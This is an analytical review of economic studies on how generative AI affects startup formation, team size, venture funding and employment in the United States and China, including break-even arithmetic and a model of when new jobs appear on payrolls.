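The plan registered at the start of the trial in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025) defines "demand for labor" as the number of distinct skills sought in the job postings founders expected to make, not the number of employees. A founder who wants one programmer and one salesperson counts the same as one who wants three of each. Demand for capital is likewise the investment founders expected to need. An unchanged result therefore shows that founders were looking for as many kinds of skill as before. It doesn't show whether they would hire as many people or how much labor went into each dollar of revenue.

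Revenue was also a secondary outcome in the plan. The primary outcomes were the number of uses for AI, an index of progress, and whether the startup was still operating six months later. The revenue gains were concentrated among the most successful startups, so a few companies could strongly influence the 1.9 figure. This makes the direction of the result more reliable than its size.

Gupta and colleagues' finding of job losses doesn't conflict with the trial's finding of no change, because the two studies make different comparisons. For example, a startup that would have ten employees if generative AI didn't exist might need 9.7 when it uses AI in the obvious places. If its founder then learns to use AI throughout the company, each task takes fewer people, but the company also sells more, so it may still need 9.7. Gupta and colleagues' method is designed to detect the drop from 10 to 9.7.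 The trial would find no difference, because both of its groups already had AI.

The median team in the trial also had only four people, many of them presumably founders, so there were few employees to cut. A 3% reduction in a team that size would be about an eighth of one person. The program lasted only a few months, whereas Gupta and colleagues followed startups for almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Because the trial included companies from several continents, the American funding slump probably affected its result less, but the result is also weaker evidence about American startups in particular.

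The results on funding can be reconciled in a similar way. Founders in the trial expected to need less capital, while exposed startups in the American study raised more. A startup that can grow on little money attracts investors, who may offer it more than it needs. *Mapping AI into Production* reports that investment rose at the top of the range even as demand for capital fell.

### Did contractors fill the gap?

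Walker suspects that part of the decline in Carta's count reflects offshore teams and people who work for several companies at once, since neither group usually holds equity. The smaller decline in Revelio's count would fit this explanation, because contractors can appear in online profiles.

Ramp's payment data offer little support for it, at least for freelancers hired through online marketplaces. Stevens found that marketplaces' share of all spending by the firms in the data fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. Some of the decline in marketplaces' share came from growth in other spending, but by the third quarter of 2024 the amount spent on marketplaces was falling too. Firms can drop a freelancer more easily than an employee, so if AI was replacing employees in the winter of 2022, freelance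 spending should have fallen well before 2024. However, the data cover firms of all ages and leave out the arrangements Walker has in mind, which are agencies and overseas contractors paid in other ways.

The estimate that $0.03 of AI spending replaced $1 of freelance work applies to firms that had spent at least three-quarters of their budgets on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT. These firms must have been rare or very small, because marketplaces took less than 1% of spending overall. By 2025 the marketplaces' share of their budgets had fallen 15 percentage points relative to the least dependent firms, while the share going to AI companies had risen 0.8 points. Stevens puts the saving at 20 to 25 times the cost of the AI, although $0.03 for each dollar would make it about 33 times. For firms that had spent between half and three-quarters of their budgets on freelancers, the $0.30 estimate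 was statistically significant only in the final quarter.

Even the less favorable estimate would mean a large saving if AI did the same work. A founder who built a company with freelancers and later replaced some of them with AI would be paying for less human work, but the company's payroll would not change, so Carta and Gusto would record no lost jobs.

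## Is AI leading people to start more firms, and of what kind?

AI has probably led people to start companies that wouldn't otherwise exist. In both the United States and China, the number of new firms has grown more where AI is most useful, and the additional firms are mostly small. It is much less clear how many there are, because American estimates run from about 4% to over 20%, and the shift to remote work could explain part of the increase. The studies of job losses don't help answer this question, since they cover startups that were already operating when ChatGPT came out.

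### Applications in late 2026

Americans filed 501,609 business applications in October 2026, 6.0% fewer than in September (Nordqvist, *US business applications fell faster than projected employer startups*, 2026) and 13% fewer than the 578,926 the U.S. Census Bureau counted in July. The October total was still almost the same as the 498,416 filed a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database (*Business Applications*, 2026).

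Businesses that will probably never employ anyone cause some of these swings. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics, February 2026* (2026), total applications fell by 5.8% that February. Retail applications fell by 29.7%, a loss of slightly more applications than the whole national drop. "High-propensity" applications, which have features that predict a payroll, fell by only 1.2%. The bureau had just removed applications connected with internet sales from this series after reviewing which features predict a payroll. About 8% of February's applications (38,235 of 496,443) gave a date for paying first wages.

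### Four percent or twenty?

Bena and colleagues produced both the lowest and the highest of the American estimates. For each, they compared industries above and below the median on their index of Claude use, before and after generative AI spread in late 2022. In Census data on business applications, which divide the economy into about 20 broad sectors, monthly applications rose 3.8% more in sectors above the median than in those below it. They also compared 286 narrower industries using Data Axle, a commercial directory of American businesses, and found that the number of new firms rose over 20% more in industries above the median.

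Data for broad sectors can hide AI's effect on the number of new firms. Professional services, for example, includes programmers, photographers and vets, so a boom in software companies is harder to see when they are counted with businesses that AI has hardly affected.

The 20% is also an average across industries, not the increase in the national total of new firms. The median industry in the Data Axle sample had seven new firms a year, and the average one had 63. An industry that goes from seven new firms to nine affects the estimate about as much as one that goes from 700 to 900. A few extra firms in each of many small industries could therefore produce a large average percentage increase while adding few companies overall.

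The data also leave out most new firms. They include an average of 63 a year in each of 286 industries, or about 18,000 in total, while the Census Bureau counts over 500,000 new firms with a payroll. Data Axle finds businesses through directories, registrations and utility connections, and the researchers kept only those with a single location. If the few firms it picks up soon after founding are unusual, the 20% figure may not hold for the rest.

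The larger estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 47%, so the two results don't contradict each other. Marchesi and Tang's *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), which uses its own index of how much AI tools can help in each industry, puts the increase at over 10%. The 3.8% estimate is the better guide to the national number of new businesses because the applications cover far more of them, though many applicants never open a business.

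### More applications, fewer plans to hire

Even the 3.8% depends on how one sets up the comparison. Gallacher used the same Census series with a different exposure index and a baseline going back to 2004. He found that exposed sectors had a positive but not statistically significant advantage on average over the whole period from November 2022 to March 2026.

His month-by-month estimates suggest that this is because the average includes a flat year, which hides the later growth. Exposed sectors pulled ahead briefly in early 2023, lost their lead for about a year, and pulled ahead again from the spring of 2024. From that May onward, every monthly estimate was statistically significant, and the gap kept widening. Gallacher suggests that founders first experimented with ChatGPT and later gained more from AI agents, which can carry out a sequence of tasks.

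The growth was uneven even among exposed sectors. Gallacher's figures, added together, show that monthly applications rose by about 14% between October 2022 and March 2026, and that professional services accounted for about 41% of the increase. Applications in finance, the most exposed sector, rose by only 6.7%.

Applications from people who seemed likely to hire went the other way. Gallacher's regression results imply the following averages, which give small and large sectors equal weight:

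| Type of application | Average change across 19 sectors, October 2022 to March 2026 |
|---|---|
| All applications | +14% |
| High-propensity | −12% |
| From corporations | −14% |
| With planned wages | −27% |

Gallacher's figures give little support to his suggestion that AI is producing more one-person businesses. He takes the decline in the share of applications with planned wages as a hint of this, but if AI were persuading founders to do without staff, the share should have fallen most in the exposed sectors. His fitted lines show a fall of about 35% in a sector one point above zero on the exposure index and about 37% in a sector one point below. Unless AI helps plumbers avoid hiring as much as it helps accountants, the main cause was probably something that affected every kind of business, such as higher interest rates or the fading of the pandemic boom.

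Many of the new businesses may be sidelines. Wink (2026) reports in *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies* that solo filings have doubled since 2019, while the number of full-time owners has stayed flat and plans to hire have fallen.

The Census Bureau's projections of how many applicants will hire are more encouraging for jobs than the applications themselves. Bena and colleagues found that the projected number of applicants who would have a payroll within a year rose 5.6% more in sectors exposed to AI, and Gallacher found a similar pattern. But as of early 2026, the bureau had actual hiring figures only for businesses that applied by December 2022. For later applicants, it uses a statistical model to estimate how many will hire. If AI has made founders less likely to hire than similar founders used to be, these projections will be too high until the bureau revises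 them.

### Remote work and the pandemic

People mostly do AI-exposed jobs at a computer, so they can usually do them from home. Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, the correlation between AI exposure and the share of jobs that people can do remotely is 0.91, which makes it nearly impossible to tell the two apart, so he repeated the analysis using 82 narrower industries.

When he considered AI exposure alone, each additional point on the index was associated with about 16 percentage points more growth in applications between October 2022 and December 2025. When he added remote work, the AI estimate fell to −7 and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the remote-work estimate stayed large and clearly positive. An exposure index limited to language models gave much the same result.

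Gallacher objects to this test, arguing that the ability to work remotely is almost a byproduct of AI exposure, so controlling for it removes part of the effect he is trying to measure. That is a good reason not to conclude that AI discouraged new firms, but it doesn't show that AI encouraged them, since a lasting preference for working from home could have raised applications in the same industries.

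The timing fits AI better than remote work. Remote work spread in 2020, but the steady rise in exposed sectors began in 2024. Remote work could have had a delayed effect, perhaps because people who began working at home in the pandemic took several years to start a business, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap that was still growing in 2026.

Bena and colleagues checked whether exposed industries were just recovering from lockdowns. Their estimates got larger when they left out 2020. They also let industries with many closures in 2020 and 2021 follow their own trends, which didn't change the results. A rebound from the pandemic therefore seems unlikely to explain the findings, but neither check addresses remote work.

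### The evidence from China

Cai and colleagues compared places rather than industries. They divided China into hexagons of about five square kilometers and located over 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. A hexagon counted as rich in AI skills if anyone there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019. After ChatGPT's release, these hexagons each gained about five more new firms per quarter than others in the same city. That adds up to about 51,000 firms a quarter, or 6.0% of all new firms in China.

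The whole increase came from firms with less than 1 million yuan in registered capital (the sum owners pledge to the company). Registrations of larger firms fell. Retail, business services and online platforms gained most, while construction and manufacturing lost slightly.

A general boom in innovative neighborhoods would have produced a similar pattern, so Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with patents unrelated to AI, and the effect largely disappeared. They also sorted places by how many firms had opened there before 2019, after removing the part of that number connected with AI patents, and the effect was 80% to 85% smaller. These tests make the Chinese study better evidence than the American studies that AI itself mattered.

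The 6.0% estimate is less certain than the direction of the effect, because it assumes that places without AI patents gained nothing from the technology. If they did gain, the national effect was larger. The national effect was smaller if some founders registered in a technology district instead of the next neighborhood, because each such move widens the measured difference between the two places without adding a firm to the country.

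### Companies that sell AI and companies that use it

In the United States, the best evidence that AI is behind some of the new firms is what they sell. Bena and colleagues used AI tools to search the web for information about startups listed on Crunchbase. Among those with informative enough websites, 15.6% were AI-native, and the share was 42.8% for startups founded in 2023 or later. Remote work can't explain that increase. These figures cover only the kind of innovative company that appears on Crunchbase, and the share among new restaurants or building firms must be far lower.

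AI-enabled startups are harder to identify. The search found verifiable evidence of internal AI use at 13% of the startups it could examine, most often in engineering, marketing and operations. The true share is surely higher, because companies advertise their products more than the tools they use internally. Both kinds of startup became more common after 2022, particularly in industries exposed to AI, so AI seems to have both created new products and lowered the cost of starting a business.

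Only 1.3% of the AI-native startups develop core models, data or infrastructure, while 57% sell AI products designed for a particular industry or type of work. About 44% depend heavily on models from outside suppliers, and another 51% use them to a meaningful extent. If OpenAI or Anthropic raised prices or released a competing product, it could hurt many of these startups at once.

### Smaller teams, more programmers

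New startups in exposed industries also have fewer staff. Using LinkedIn profiles, Bena and colleagues estimate that AI exposure reduced average team size at the end of the founding year by 1.1 people, or nearly 25% of the overall average of 4.6. The estimate falls to about 21% after adjusting for industry and founding year.

Teams at exposed startups shrank by about 0.7 people, or around 15%. The 25% figure combines this fall with team growth of 0.4 people at startups in less exposed industries. It measures AI's effect only if exposed startups would otherwise have grown as the others did.

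One-person startups became more common in industries exposed to AI, while startups with more than ten people became more common elsewhere. Founders often list their own company as their employer on LinkedIn, so a one-person startup in the LinkedIn data may well have no paid staff. The Data Axle records are consistent with this, since the additional firms in exposed industries were all smaller than the usual starting size.

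The jobs that disappeared were mostly not ones that AI is known to do. Bena and colleagues' estimates can be divided by how exposed each occupation is:

| Exposure of the occupation | Change in average staff at startups in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| High | +0.12 |
| Medium | −0.10 |
| Low | −0.70 |
| All occupations | −0.68 |

Across the startups in the sample, software developers rose from 6.6% of staff to 11.3%. The shares of chief executives, marketing managers and general managers fell most. Bena and colleagues suggest that AI may have taken over some coordination, or that small companies need less of it. The second explanation is more convincing for most of these declines, because a founder working with one programmer doesn't need a general manager. The number of different occupations also fell by about 0.4 at startups in exposed industries, compared with an overall average of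 3.3, while it rose slightly at other startups.

Among startups founded before ChatGPT, by contrast, exposed companies mainly lost junior staff and people doing hands-on work. A company that already has ten programmers can let two go when AI speeds up coding, but a founder with a new AI product still needs a first programmer, and may need one before anyone else. Bena and colleagues conclude that startups are creating work in the same occupations that established companies are cutting. The increase of 0.12 people per startup is small, though, and about 40% of it also occurred at startups in less exposed industries.

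The link between AI and smaller teams is clearer in data on AI companies than in data on industries exposed to AI. AI-native startups founded before 2022 began with 4.7 people on average, compared with 3.9 for those founded after 2022. The average for AI-enabled startups fell more steeply, from 7.6 to 5.4, while the average for other startups hardly changed. AI-enabled startups were still at least as large as startups with no sign of using AI. A quarter of the evidence for internal AI use came from job advertisements, so the search was more likely to find companies that were hiring.

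### New places and smaller investments

Most of the additional American firms opened away from the usual technology centers. Bena and colleagues found that outside California, Massachusetts and New York, the states with the most venture capital, the number of new firms rose about 25% more in exposed industries than in others. They found no such difference within those three states. The increase occurred only in counties that had not specialized in the industry before.

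Bena and colleagues infer that AI lets founders manage without local specialists and investors. A founder in Ohio who can't find an experienced programmer nearby may be able to build a first product with a coding assistant. But remote work could explain this finding more easily than any of their others, because a programmer who left San Francisco to work from home in Ohio and later started a company there would produce the same pattern.

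Changes in founders' LinkedIn profiles support the AI explanation. Founders in exposed industries now mention AI skills about twice as often, relative to founders in other industries, and fundraising and dealmaking skills less often. Founders may mention AI partly to impress investors, so the profiles are imperfect evidence of their skills.

Venture capitalists have also changed how they invest. Gupta and colleagues found that in more exposed markets, first investments became about 12% smaller and about 8% more numerous. At those rates, investors who would have put $1 million into each of 100 startups would instead put $880,000 into each of 108, spending about 5% less in total.

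As with cloud computing, investors can afford to back more startups when ideas are cheaper to test. Carta's reports of fewer funding rounds don't contradict this, because Gupta and colleagues compare exposed markets with less exposed ones, and rounds could be falling in both but by less in the exposed markets.

But investors can't have caused much of the rise in applications. Fewer than 1% of American firms with a payroll have ever raised venture capital, and the growth in new firms came mainly from states where venture capital is scarce.

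### Opportunity or lost jobs?

Some people start a business because they see an opportunity, and others because they can't find a job. Someone who takes up freelance work after a layoff, for example, is less likely to hire employees than someone with a new product.

Bena and colleagues found that after 2022, founders in exposed industries became more likely to have come from fast-growing employers, and no more likely to have come from employers that were cutting staff. Their previous pay had not fallen relative to that of other founders, and they were no more likely to take a pay cut when they started their company. These findings suggest that they started companies because they saw an opportunity.

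But the researchers could match founders' profiles for only about a third of the Crunchbase startups, and Crunchbase leaves out most ordinary businesses. A copywriter who loses a job to AI and registers as a freelancer would almost certainly not appear there. Growing companies also dismiss people, so an employer's growth doesn't prove that a founder left by choice. Bena and colleagues themselves cite work by Bao, Lou and Sun on the technology sector, where AI may have pushed people who lost their jobs into starting companies.

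Gupta and colleagues found little sign that people who left exposed startups went on to found their own. Wink reports that the number of full-time owners has stayed flat, which also counts against layoffs as the main cause, because people without another job would be more likely to work on their business full time. Many of the new owners may have kept their jobs. CBS News' *Entrepreneurship is booming in the U.S. Gen Zers are leading the way* attributes the surge to young Americans who are tired of working for others and have AI to help them. The evidence therefore favors opportunity as the motive for founding innovative startups, but nobody has comparable data on the founders of small businesses and sidelines, which are much more numerous.

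### Experience and quality

AI seems to have made experience running a company less important for starting one. In parts of China where AI skills were plentiful, founders who had started another firm in the previous three years accounted for a falling share of new firms. In the United States, Bena and colleagues found that founders in industries exposed to AI became less likely to have been managers and had slightly less formal education.

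Experience of the work itself still matters. The American founders had been employed for at least as many years as earlier founders, and they increasingly came from occupations where people use AI heavily. A programmer who has never managed anyone may now get help with contracts and marketing from a chatbot, but still has to recognize when the code is wrong.

It is harder to judge whether the additional companies are any good. Bena and colleagues find that founders' previous pay has not changed, and they take this as a sign that AI isn't attracting weaker founders. That inference is reasonable, but previous pay is a poor substitute for data on sales or survival, because a well-paid programmer can still start a company whose product nobody needs.

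Kim and Kang report in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (2026) that solo launches on Product Hunt surged, but solo founders did not gain a larger share of the top rankings. This suggests that AI has increased the number of products more than the number of successful ones.

The average performance of startups can fall without the best ones getting worse. Suppose 100 companies open each year and 20 do well. If cheaper tools lead to another 30 openings, and three of those do well, the success rate falls from 20% to about 18%, but the number of successful companies rises from 20 to 23.

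## Do the additional firms make up for their smaller size?

AI seems to be increasing the number of new firms while making them smaller. In the American industries most exposed to AI, the additional firms have probably made up for the smaller size so far. Two studies find somewhat more jobs at new firms in those industries than in others, and a third finds no clear difference. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small loss, and they don't show how many of the new jobs came at the expense of other companies.

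### The break-even rule

A year's new firms create as many jobs as before if

(1 + n) × (1 − d) = 1

where n is the proportional rise in the number of firms and d is the proportional fall in their average size. Solving for n gives

n = d ÷ (1 − d)

For example, 100 new firms with four employees each create 400 jobs. If new firms start with three employees, which is 25% fewer, it takes 133 of them to create 400 jobs, so the number of firms has to rise by 33%. The required rise is always larger than the fall in size, because the additional firms are small too:

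| Fall in average size | Rise in number of firms needed |
|---|---|
| 7% | 7.5% |
| 15% | 18% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |

In one version of Cai and colleagues' estimates for China, each area rich in AI skills gained about six small firms a quarter and lost about three larger ones. If each larger firm would have hired eight people, for example, the small firms would have to hire four each to make up for the loss. Cai and colleagues measure size by registered capital, so their estimates don't show whether the small firms hired enough people.

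The rule covers only the jobs at new firms. Replacing jobs lost at existing startups as well would take far more new firms, because existing startups employ many more people. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the average market had 65.5 startup jobs before ChatGPT, and only about five were at startups founded within the past year. If the older startups lose 1% of their jobs, jobs at the new ones must therefore rise 12% to replace them.

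### Three measurements

Gupta and colleagues divided their startups into 8,665 markets, each consisting of one industry in one state, and compared the more exposed half with the less exposed half. Bena and colleagues made a similar comparison between industries using the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which report employment and earnings by the age of the firm. Esposito and Zhang used Bureau of Labor Statistics data on 72 industries and estimated how job flows changed with each additional standard deviation of exposure. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals:

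| | Gupta and colleagues | Bena and colleagues | Esposito and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Startups likely to seek venture capital | Firms with a payroll | Establishments with a payroll |
| Data end in | February 2025 | 2024 | March 2026 |
| Jobs at new businesses | About +5% (−1% to +13%) | +7.4% (−1% to +17%) | +0.2 points (−3.5 to +4.0) |
| Jobs at older businesses | See below | +3.4% (−1% to +8%) | −1.1 points (−4.7 to +2.5) |
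| All jobs covered | −0.5% (−2.0% to +0.9%) | Not estimated | −0.9 points (−2.8 to +1.1) |

The points in the last column are percentages of an industry's employment in 2019, so they aren't directly comparable with the other two columns.

Gupta and colleagues' estimate for total startup employment is the most precise result in the table. It makes a fall of more than 2% in exposed markets, relative to other markets, unlikely. Their estimate for new startups is weaker, significant only at the 10% level. A February 2026 article from UNC Kenan-Flagler reported that exposed sectors had about 7% more active startups, but the April 2026 version of the study puts that increase at only about 1%, and the increase in newly founded startups at 6%.

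The 7.4% gain that Bena and colleagues found is also significant only at the 10% level. It covers firms in their first two years, so in early 2023 many of the people counted worked for firms that had opened before ChatGPT came out. Average monthly earnings at these young firms rose by $222, or about 5%, relative to those in less exposed industries. Earnings at older firms hardly changed.

Esposito and Zhang's data couldn't reliably detect a gain of this size, so their result doesn't necessarily contradict it. Between late 2022 and early 2026, openings in the average industry added jobs equal to 16.2% of 2019 employment. A 7.4% increase in that figure would be 1.2 percentage points, and the margin of error is more than three times as large. They also tried a measure of how much AI helps with the work of founding a company, which was available for 27 of the industries. The industries where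 AI helps most gained 5.7 points more from openings, but the standard error was as large as the estimate.

Their figures also split a startup's hiring between two categories. If a company opens with three employees and hires five more the next quarter, the first three count as jobs from openings and the other five as expansion at a continuing establishment. The net loss of 13.6% at continuing establishments therefore includes later hiring and closures at startups founded since ChatGPT's release, although Esposito and Zhang describe it as a loss at businesses that were operating before then. Their model predicts the lack of any link with exposure if AI's effects spread slowly, but we would also see no link if AI had no effect on payrolls.

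### Why the parts don't multiply to the totals

The first two studies both report job gains where the break-even rule implies losses. Bena and colleagues report 20% more new firms and teams about 25% smaller. Multiplying 1.20 by 0.75 gives 0.90, or 10% fewer jobs, but they report 7.4% more. Gupta and colleagues report 6% more new startups that are 7% smaller, which implies about 1% fewer jobs, but they report 5% more.

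Chance could explain some of the first discrepancy. With teams 25% smaller, a 7.4% gain in jobs would need 43% more firms, which is just inside the confidence interval for the number of new firms. A likelier explanation is that Bena and colleagues took each figure from a different source:

- The number of new firms comes from Data Axle, which misses most of them.
- Team size comes from LinkedIn profiles for Crunchbase startups, and can include unpaid founders.
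- Total jobs come from payroll records for young firms of every kind, including restaurants and builders.

"Exposed" also means different things in these sources. On the study's exposure index, three-quarters of the industries in the Data Axle sample score 0.008 or less, while 99% of the Crunchbase startups score at least 0.019. Nearly every startup counted as low-exposure in the team-size comparison would therefore count as high-exposure in the comparison for new firms. The 25% difference is between very exposed and fairly exposed startups, and there is no good reason to apply it to the average new firm in an exposed industry.

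In Data Axle's figures, the number of new firms below the usual starting size rose by about 26% in exposed industries relative to other industries. The number above it fell by about 9%, but that estimate isn't clearly different from zero. An average industry had 34 small new firms and 29 larger ones a year. If the small ones had two employees each and the larger ones eight, the rise in small firms alone would add 6% to the jobs at new firms. If the 9% fall in larger firms is real, the total would drop by 1%. The change in jobs therefore depends more on whether slightly fewer larger firms started than on the many additional small ones.

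For Gupta and colleagues, the main problem is averaging. A market with no new startups has no average size, so their estimate of size uses only 29% of the observations, while the estimate of jobs uses all of them. The size estimate also counts a market with one new startup about as heavily as a market with 20. Consider two markets where new startups have six employees each at first:

| | Before | After |
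|---|---|---|
| Large market | 20 startups with 6 employees | 22 startups with 6 employees |
| Small market | 1 startup with 6 employees | 1 startup with 3 employees |
| Number of startups | 21 | 23 (+10%) |
| Average of the two markets' sizes | 6 | 4.5 (−25%) |
| Total jobs | 126 | 135 (+7%) |

Multiplying the changes in number and size would give 18% fewer jobs, but there are actually 7% more. The figures for startups of all ages have the same problem. The number of startups rose by 0.9% and their average size fell by 4.5%, which would mean almost 4% fewer jobs, but the measured total fell by only 0.5%.

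These differences matter for the study's main conclusion, that new startups largely offset the jobs lost at existing ones. At the market level, the average size of existing startups fell by about 5%, but average size can fall without any job losses. Startups founded after ChatGPT count as existing ones after a year, and because they began smaller, they lower the average. If the fall did reflect a 5% loss of jobs, new startups would need about 60% more jobs to replace them, and they had only 5% more.

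Gupta and colleagues' comparison of individual startups is a better guide to the loss. Its main estimate implies that employment falls by about 0.8% for every additional 10 percentage points of tasks exposed to AI. If exposure differs by 10 points between the two halves of the markets, jobs at new startups would have to rise by about 9% to replace the loss, and the measured 5% rise would replace roughly half of it. A wider gap would leave more of the loss unreplaced. The 5% is imprecise, so a full offset is still possible, but total employment probably held up mainly because the loss at existing startups was small.

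### Jobs taken from other companies

Gupta and colleagues' total leaves out older companies. If a new startup sells automated bookkeeping and takes clients from an accounting firm founded in 1990, the total includes the startup's employees but not any jobs lost at the accounting firm.

Bena and colleagues do include older firms, and found no significant change in their employment. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the industry's total employment rose, because very young firms have so few of its jobs. If they have 5%, a 7.4% gain adds less than 0.4% to the industry's employment. A fall of 0.4% at older firms would cancel that gain, and the estimate for older firms could easily be wrong by ten times that amount. Employment at older firms could also have risen enough to create far more jobs than the new firms did.

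New startups may also compete with one another for money. An investor who backs an additional software startup in an exposed market may pass over a medical device company in a less exposed one. Suppose each market would have had 100 new startups, but investors fund three more in the exposed market and three fewer in the other. The exposed market then has 103 and the other has 97, a gap of about 6%, but the country has no additional startups. Gupta and colleagues found that the more exposed investors made more investments without clearly spending more in total, so some of the additional startups probably exist because each one needed less money. It is unknown how many simply displaced startups elsewhere.

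For these reasons, multiplying 7.4% by the number of people at young firms wouldn't give the number of jobs AI has created nationally. The 7.4% is also an average that weights small and large industries equally, so it could be well above or below the percentage change in total jobs, even within the exposed industries.

### Whether the jobs last

A gain in the first year or two can disappear later. Before AI, about 80% of the jobs at new firms started in a given year remained after five years. If new firms now start with 7.4% more jobs in total, a drop in that share to 74.5% would erase the gain after five years. A drop to about 76% would erase a 5% gain.

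The early evidence is mixed. According to Esposito and Zhang, *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* found that new firms in the industries where AI helps founders most have become more likely to survive and grow. If so, the share of jobs that last could rise above 80%. But teams still lead in the Product Hunt rankings that Kim and Kang studied, which is a reason to doubt that many of the additional one-person companies will grow.

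The startups founded in a given year, taken together, keep most of their jobs only because a few grow fast, and a thousand additional one-person companies may include very few fast growers. But their founders may hire once they have a product that sells, and then starting small would matter less than the break-even rule suggests. The oldest startups founded since ChatGPT's release are only about four years old, so nobody can calculate their five-year figure yet.

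### Different people in different jobs

Even where the number of jobs hasn't changed, the new startups often don't hire the people who lost jobs. Gupta and colleagues found that the share of staff at manager level or above rose by almost 0.6 percentage points in exposed markets, from 58.9%. Combined with the 0.5% fall in total employment, this implies about 2% fewer junior jobs and slightly more senior ones. This calculation is rough because the estimated change in the share weights every market equally.

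New startups, by contrast, have kept hiring for the work that AI does most. The break-even rule shows what this means for different occupations. Taking Bena and colleagues' estimates for startups in exposed industries, relative to other startups, as percentages of the average number of staff gives:

| Exposure of the occupation | Change in staff per startup | Rise in number of startups needed to break even |
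|---|---|---|
| High, such as programmers | +16% | None |
| Medium | −37% | 59% |
| Low, such as general managers | −26% | 36% |
| All occupations | −24% | 32% |

Any increase in the number of startups adds jobs for programmers, but only a very large increase would maintain the number of jobs in less exposed occupations. The 16% gain in programmers per startup shrinks to about 5%, and is no longer clearly different from zero, after adjusting for industry and founding year. Even if startups hire only as many programmers as before, each one that wouldn't otherwise have existed still adds programming jobs.

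This shift could also explain part of the rise in earnings. Bena and colleagues take higher pay at young firms as a sign that they want more workers. But if software developers earned $10,000 a month and everyone else $4,000, the increase of almost five percentage points in developers' share of staff in the LinkedIn data would lift average pay by 6% even if nobody got a raise. The shift was probably smaller at young firms in general, so higher demand for workers may still account for some of the rise in earnings.

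The two groups would match up most simply if programmers who left existing startups joined new ones. This appears to have been uncommon in Gupta and colleagues' data. At a startup fully exposed to AI, departures to less exposed occupations rose by an amount equal to 37% of the normal departure rate, while departures to more exposed ones fell by 26%. If new startups had been hiring most of these people for similar work, moves into exposed occupations should have fallen less.

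Experience may be part of the reason. A startup with two or three employees has little time to train anyone, and Bena and colleagues suggest that new graduates may need training programs because startups value experience. Location may matter too. California, New York and Massachusetts had over a third of the existing startups that Gupta and colleagues studied, while Bena and colleagues found the additional firms in other states. A junior designer who loses a job in San Francisco gains little when a new company in Ohio hires an experienced programmer, even though total employment stays the same.

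## Why might lost jobs be recorded before new ones?

A company that already has customers can start using a cheaper method within weeks, while a founder has to build a product and find buyers before hiring anyone. If AI both eliminates and creates jobs, the losses may come first, and a count taken today would miss many of the gains. Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* lists the strength and speed of job creation as one of the two core disputes about AI and work. Esposito and Zhang have modeled this timing argument. It is plausible, but current payroll data can't confirm it because their model predicts almost no visible effect on jobs so far.

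### From project to payroll

Esposito and Zhang compare two software businesses. An established company that uses AI to resolve support tickets already has a product, customers and a standard for judging answers, so each ticket soon takes less staff time. A founder who uses AI to write software also finishes the code sooner, but still has to test demand, make the product reliable and win customers.

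The model keeps count of unfinished projects and of products on sale:

yearly change in unfinished projects = new starts − (completion rate + abandonment rate) × unfinished projects

yearly change in products on sale = completion rate × unfinished projects − exit rate × products on sale

In the main version, each year about 16% of unfinished projects reach the market, founders abandon another 5%, and 5% of products on sale disappear. Suppose AI leads people to start 100 extra projects a year and these rates stay the same. There would be about 7 extra products on sale after one year, 27 after two and 130 after five. About 310 of the extra projects would still be unfinished after five years.

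In the model, founders do all the work of starting a project and account for 80% of the cost of developing it. Their time is unpaid, so a rush of new projects adds little to payrolls before the products launch. Paid hours come from three sources:

paid hours = labor per unit × output + upkeep of products on sale + paid work on unfinished projects

When AI reduces labor per unit, paid hours get back to their old level only if

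new labor per unit × extra output + extra upkeep + extra paid development ≥ labor saved on the old output

For example, suppose an economy makes 1,000 units at one hour of labor each. If AI cuts the labor per unit to 0.95 hours, making those units takes 50 fewer hours. Selling 40 more units adds back 38 hours, so upkeep and development must add the other 12 for total hours to recover. This condition is a matter of accounting and holds in any economy, so it is not by itself a reason to expect a recovery.

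### Slow sales matter more than slow startups

The wait for new products causes hardly any job loss in the model. If sales of existing products could rise at once, a sudden improvement in AI would cut paid hours by only 0.07%. The losses become large when Esposito and Zhang also make sales of existing products slow to rise. In a year, an existing product's sales close only about 18% of the gap to the level its lower costs would support, so closing half the gap takes about three and a half years. Until sales catch up, the firm needs fewer hours of work.

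The simulations raise the efficiency of AI computing by 50% and reduce the basic effort of starting a project by 25%. The results depend on how fast the efficiency gain arrives and how fast existing products can grow:

| Arrival of the efficiency gain | Growth in existing products' sales | Largest fall in paid hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | Immediate | 0.07% | 4.1 |
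| All at once | Gradual | 4.6% | 3.0 |
| All at once | None | 4.5% | 11.1 |
| Over two years | Gradual | 1.1% | 4.3 |
| Over seven years | Gradual | 0.23% | 6.8 |
| Over seven years | None | 0.59% | 11.1 |

If the gain is spread over seven years, sales can grow while the savings are still being made, so the dip shrinks to about two hours in every thousand.

The third row is the most informative about startups. It assumes existing products never sell more, and new products then need 11 years to restore paid hours. The three-year recovery in the second row therefore depends heavily on sales growth in existing products. The model also doesn't assign products to firms, so an established company, rather than startups, could launch all the new ones.

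The three-year recovery also depends on a large pay cut. Real wages fall by 9% at first in the sudden case, which makes expansion cheaper. Nobody in the model is unemployed, since people work less when pay is lower. If employers dismissed people instead of cutting their pay, the recovery would probably take longer. This matters less in the seven-year case, where wages fall by only 0.1%.

### Whether richer people choose to work less

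After 15 years in the seven-year case, consumption is 6.6% higher, wages are 4.6% higher and paid hours are 0.32% higher. The gain in hours is small because two effects nearly cancel out. Higher wages make an extra hour of work more rewarding, but richer households can afford more free time:

change in paid hours ≈ ½ × (change in wages − σ × change in consumption)

Here σ measures how strongly rising consumption makes people want to work less. Varying it in the version where sales grow immediately changes the long-run result:

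| σ | Paid hours after 15 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.3% |
| 0.5 | +0.5% |
| 0.6 (main version) | +0.3% |
| 0.75 | −0.1% |
| 1 | −0.6% |

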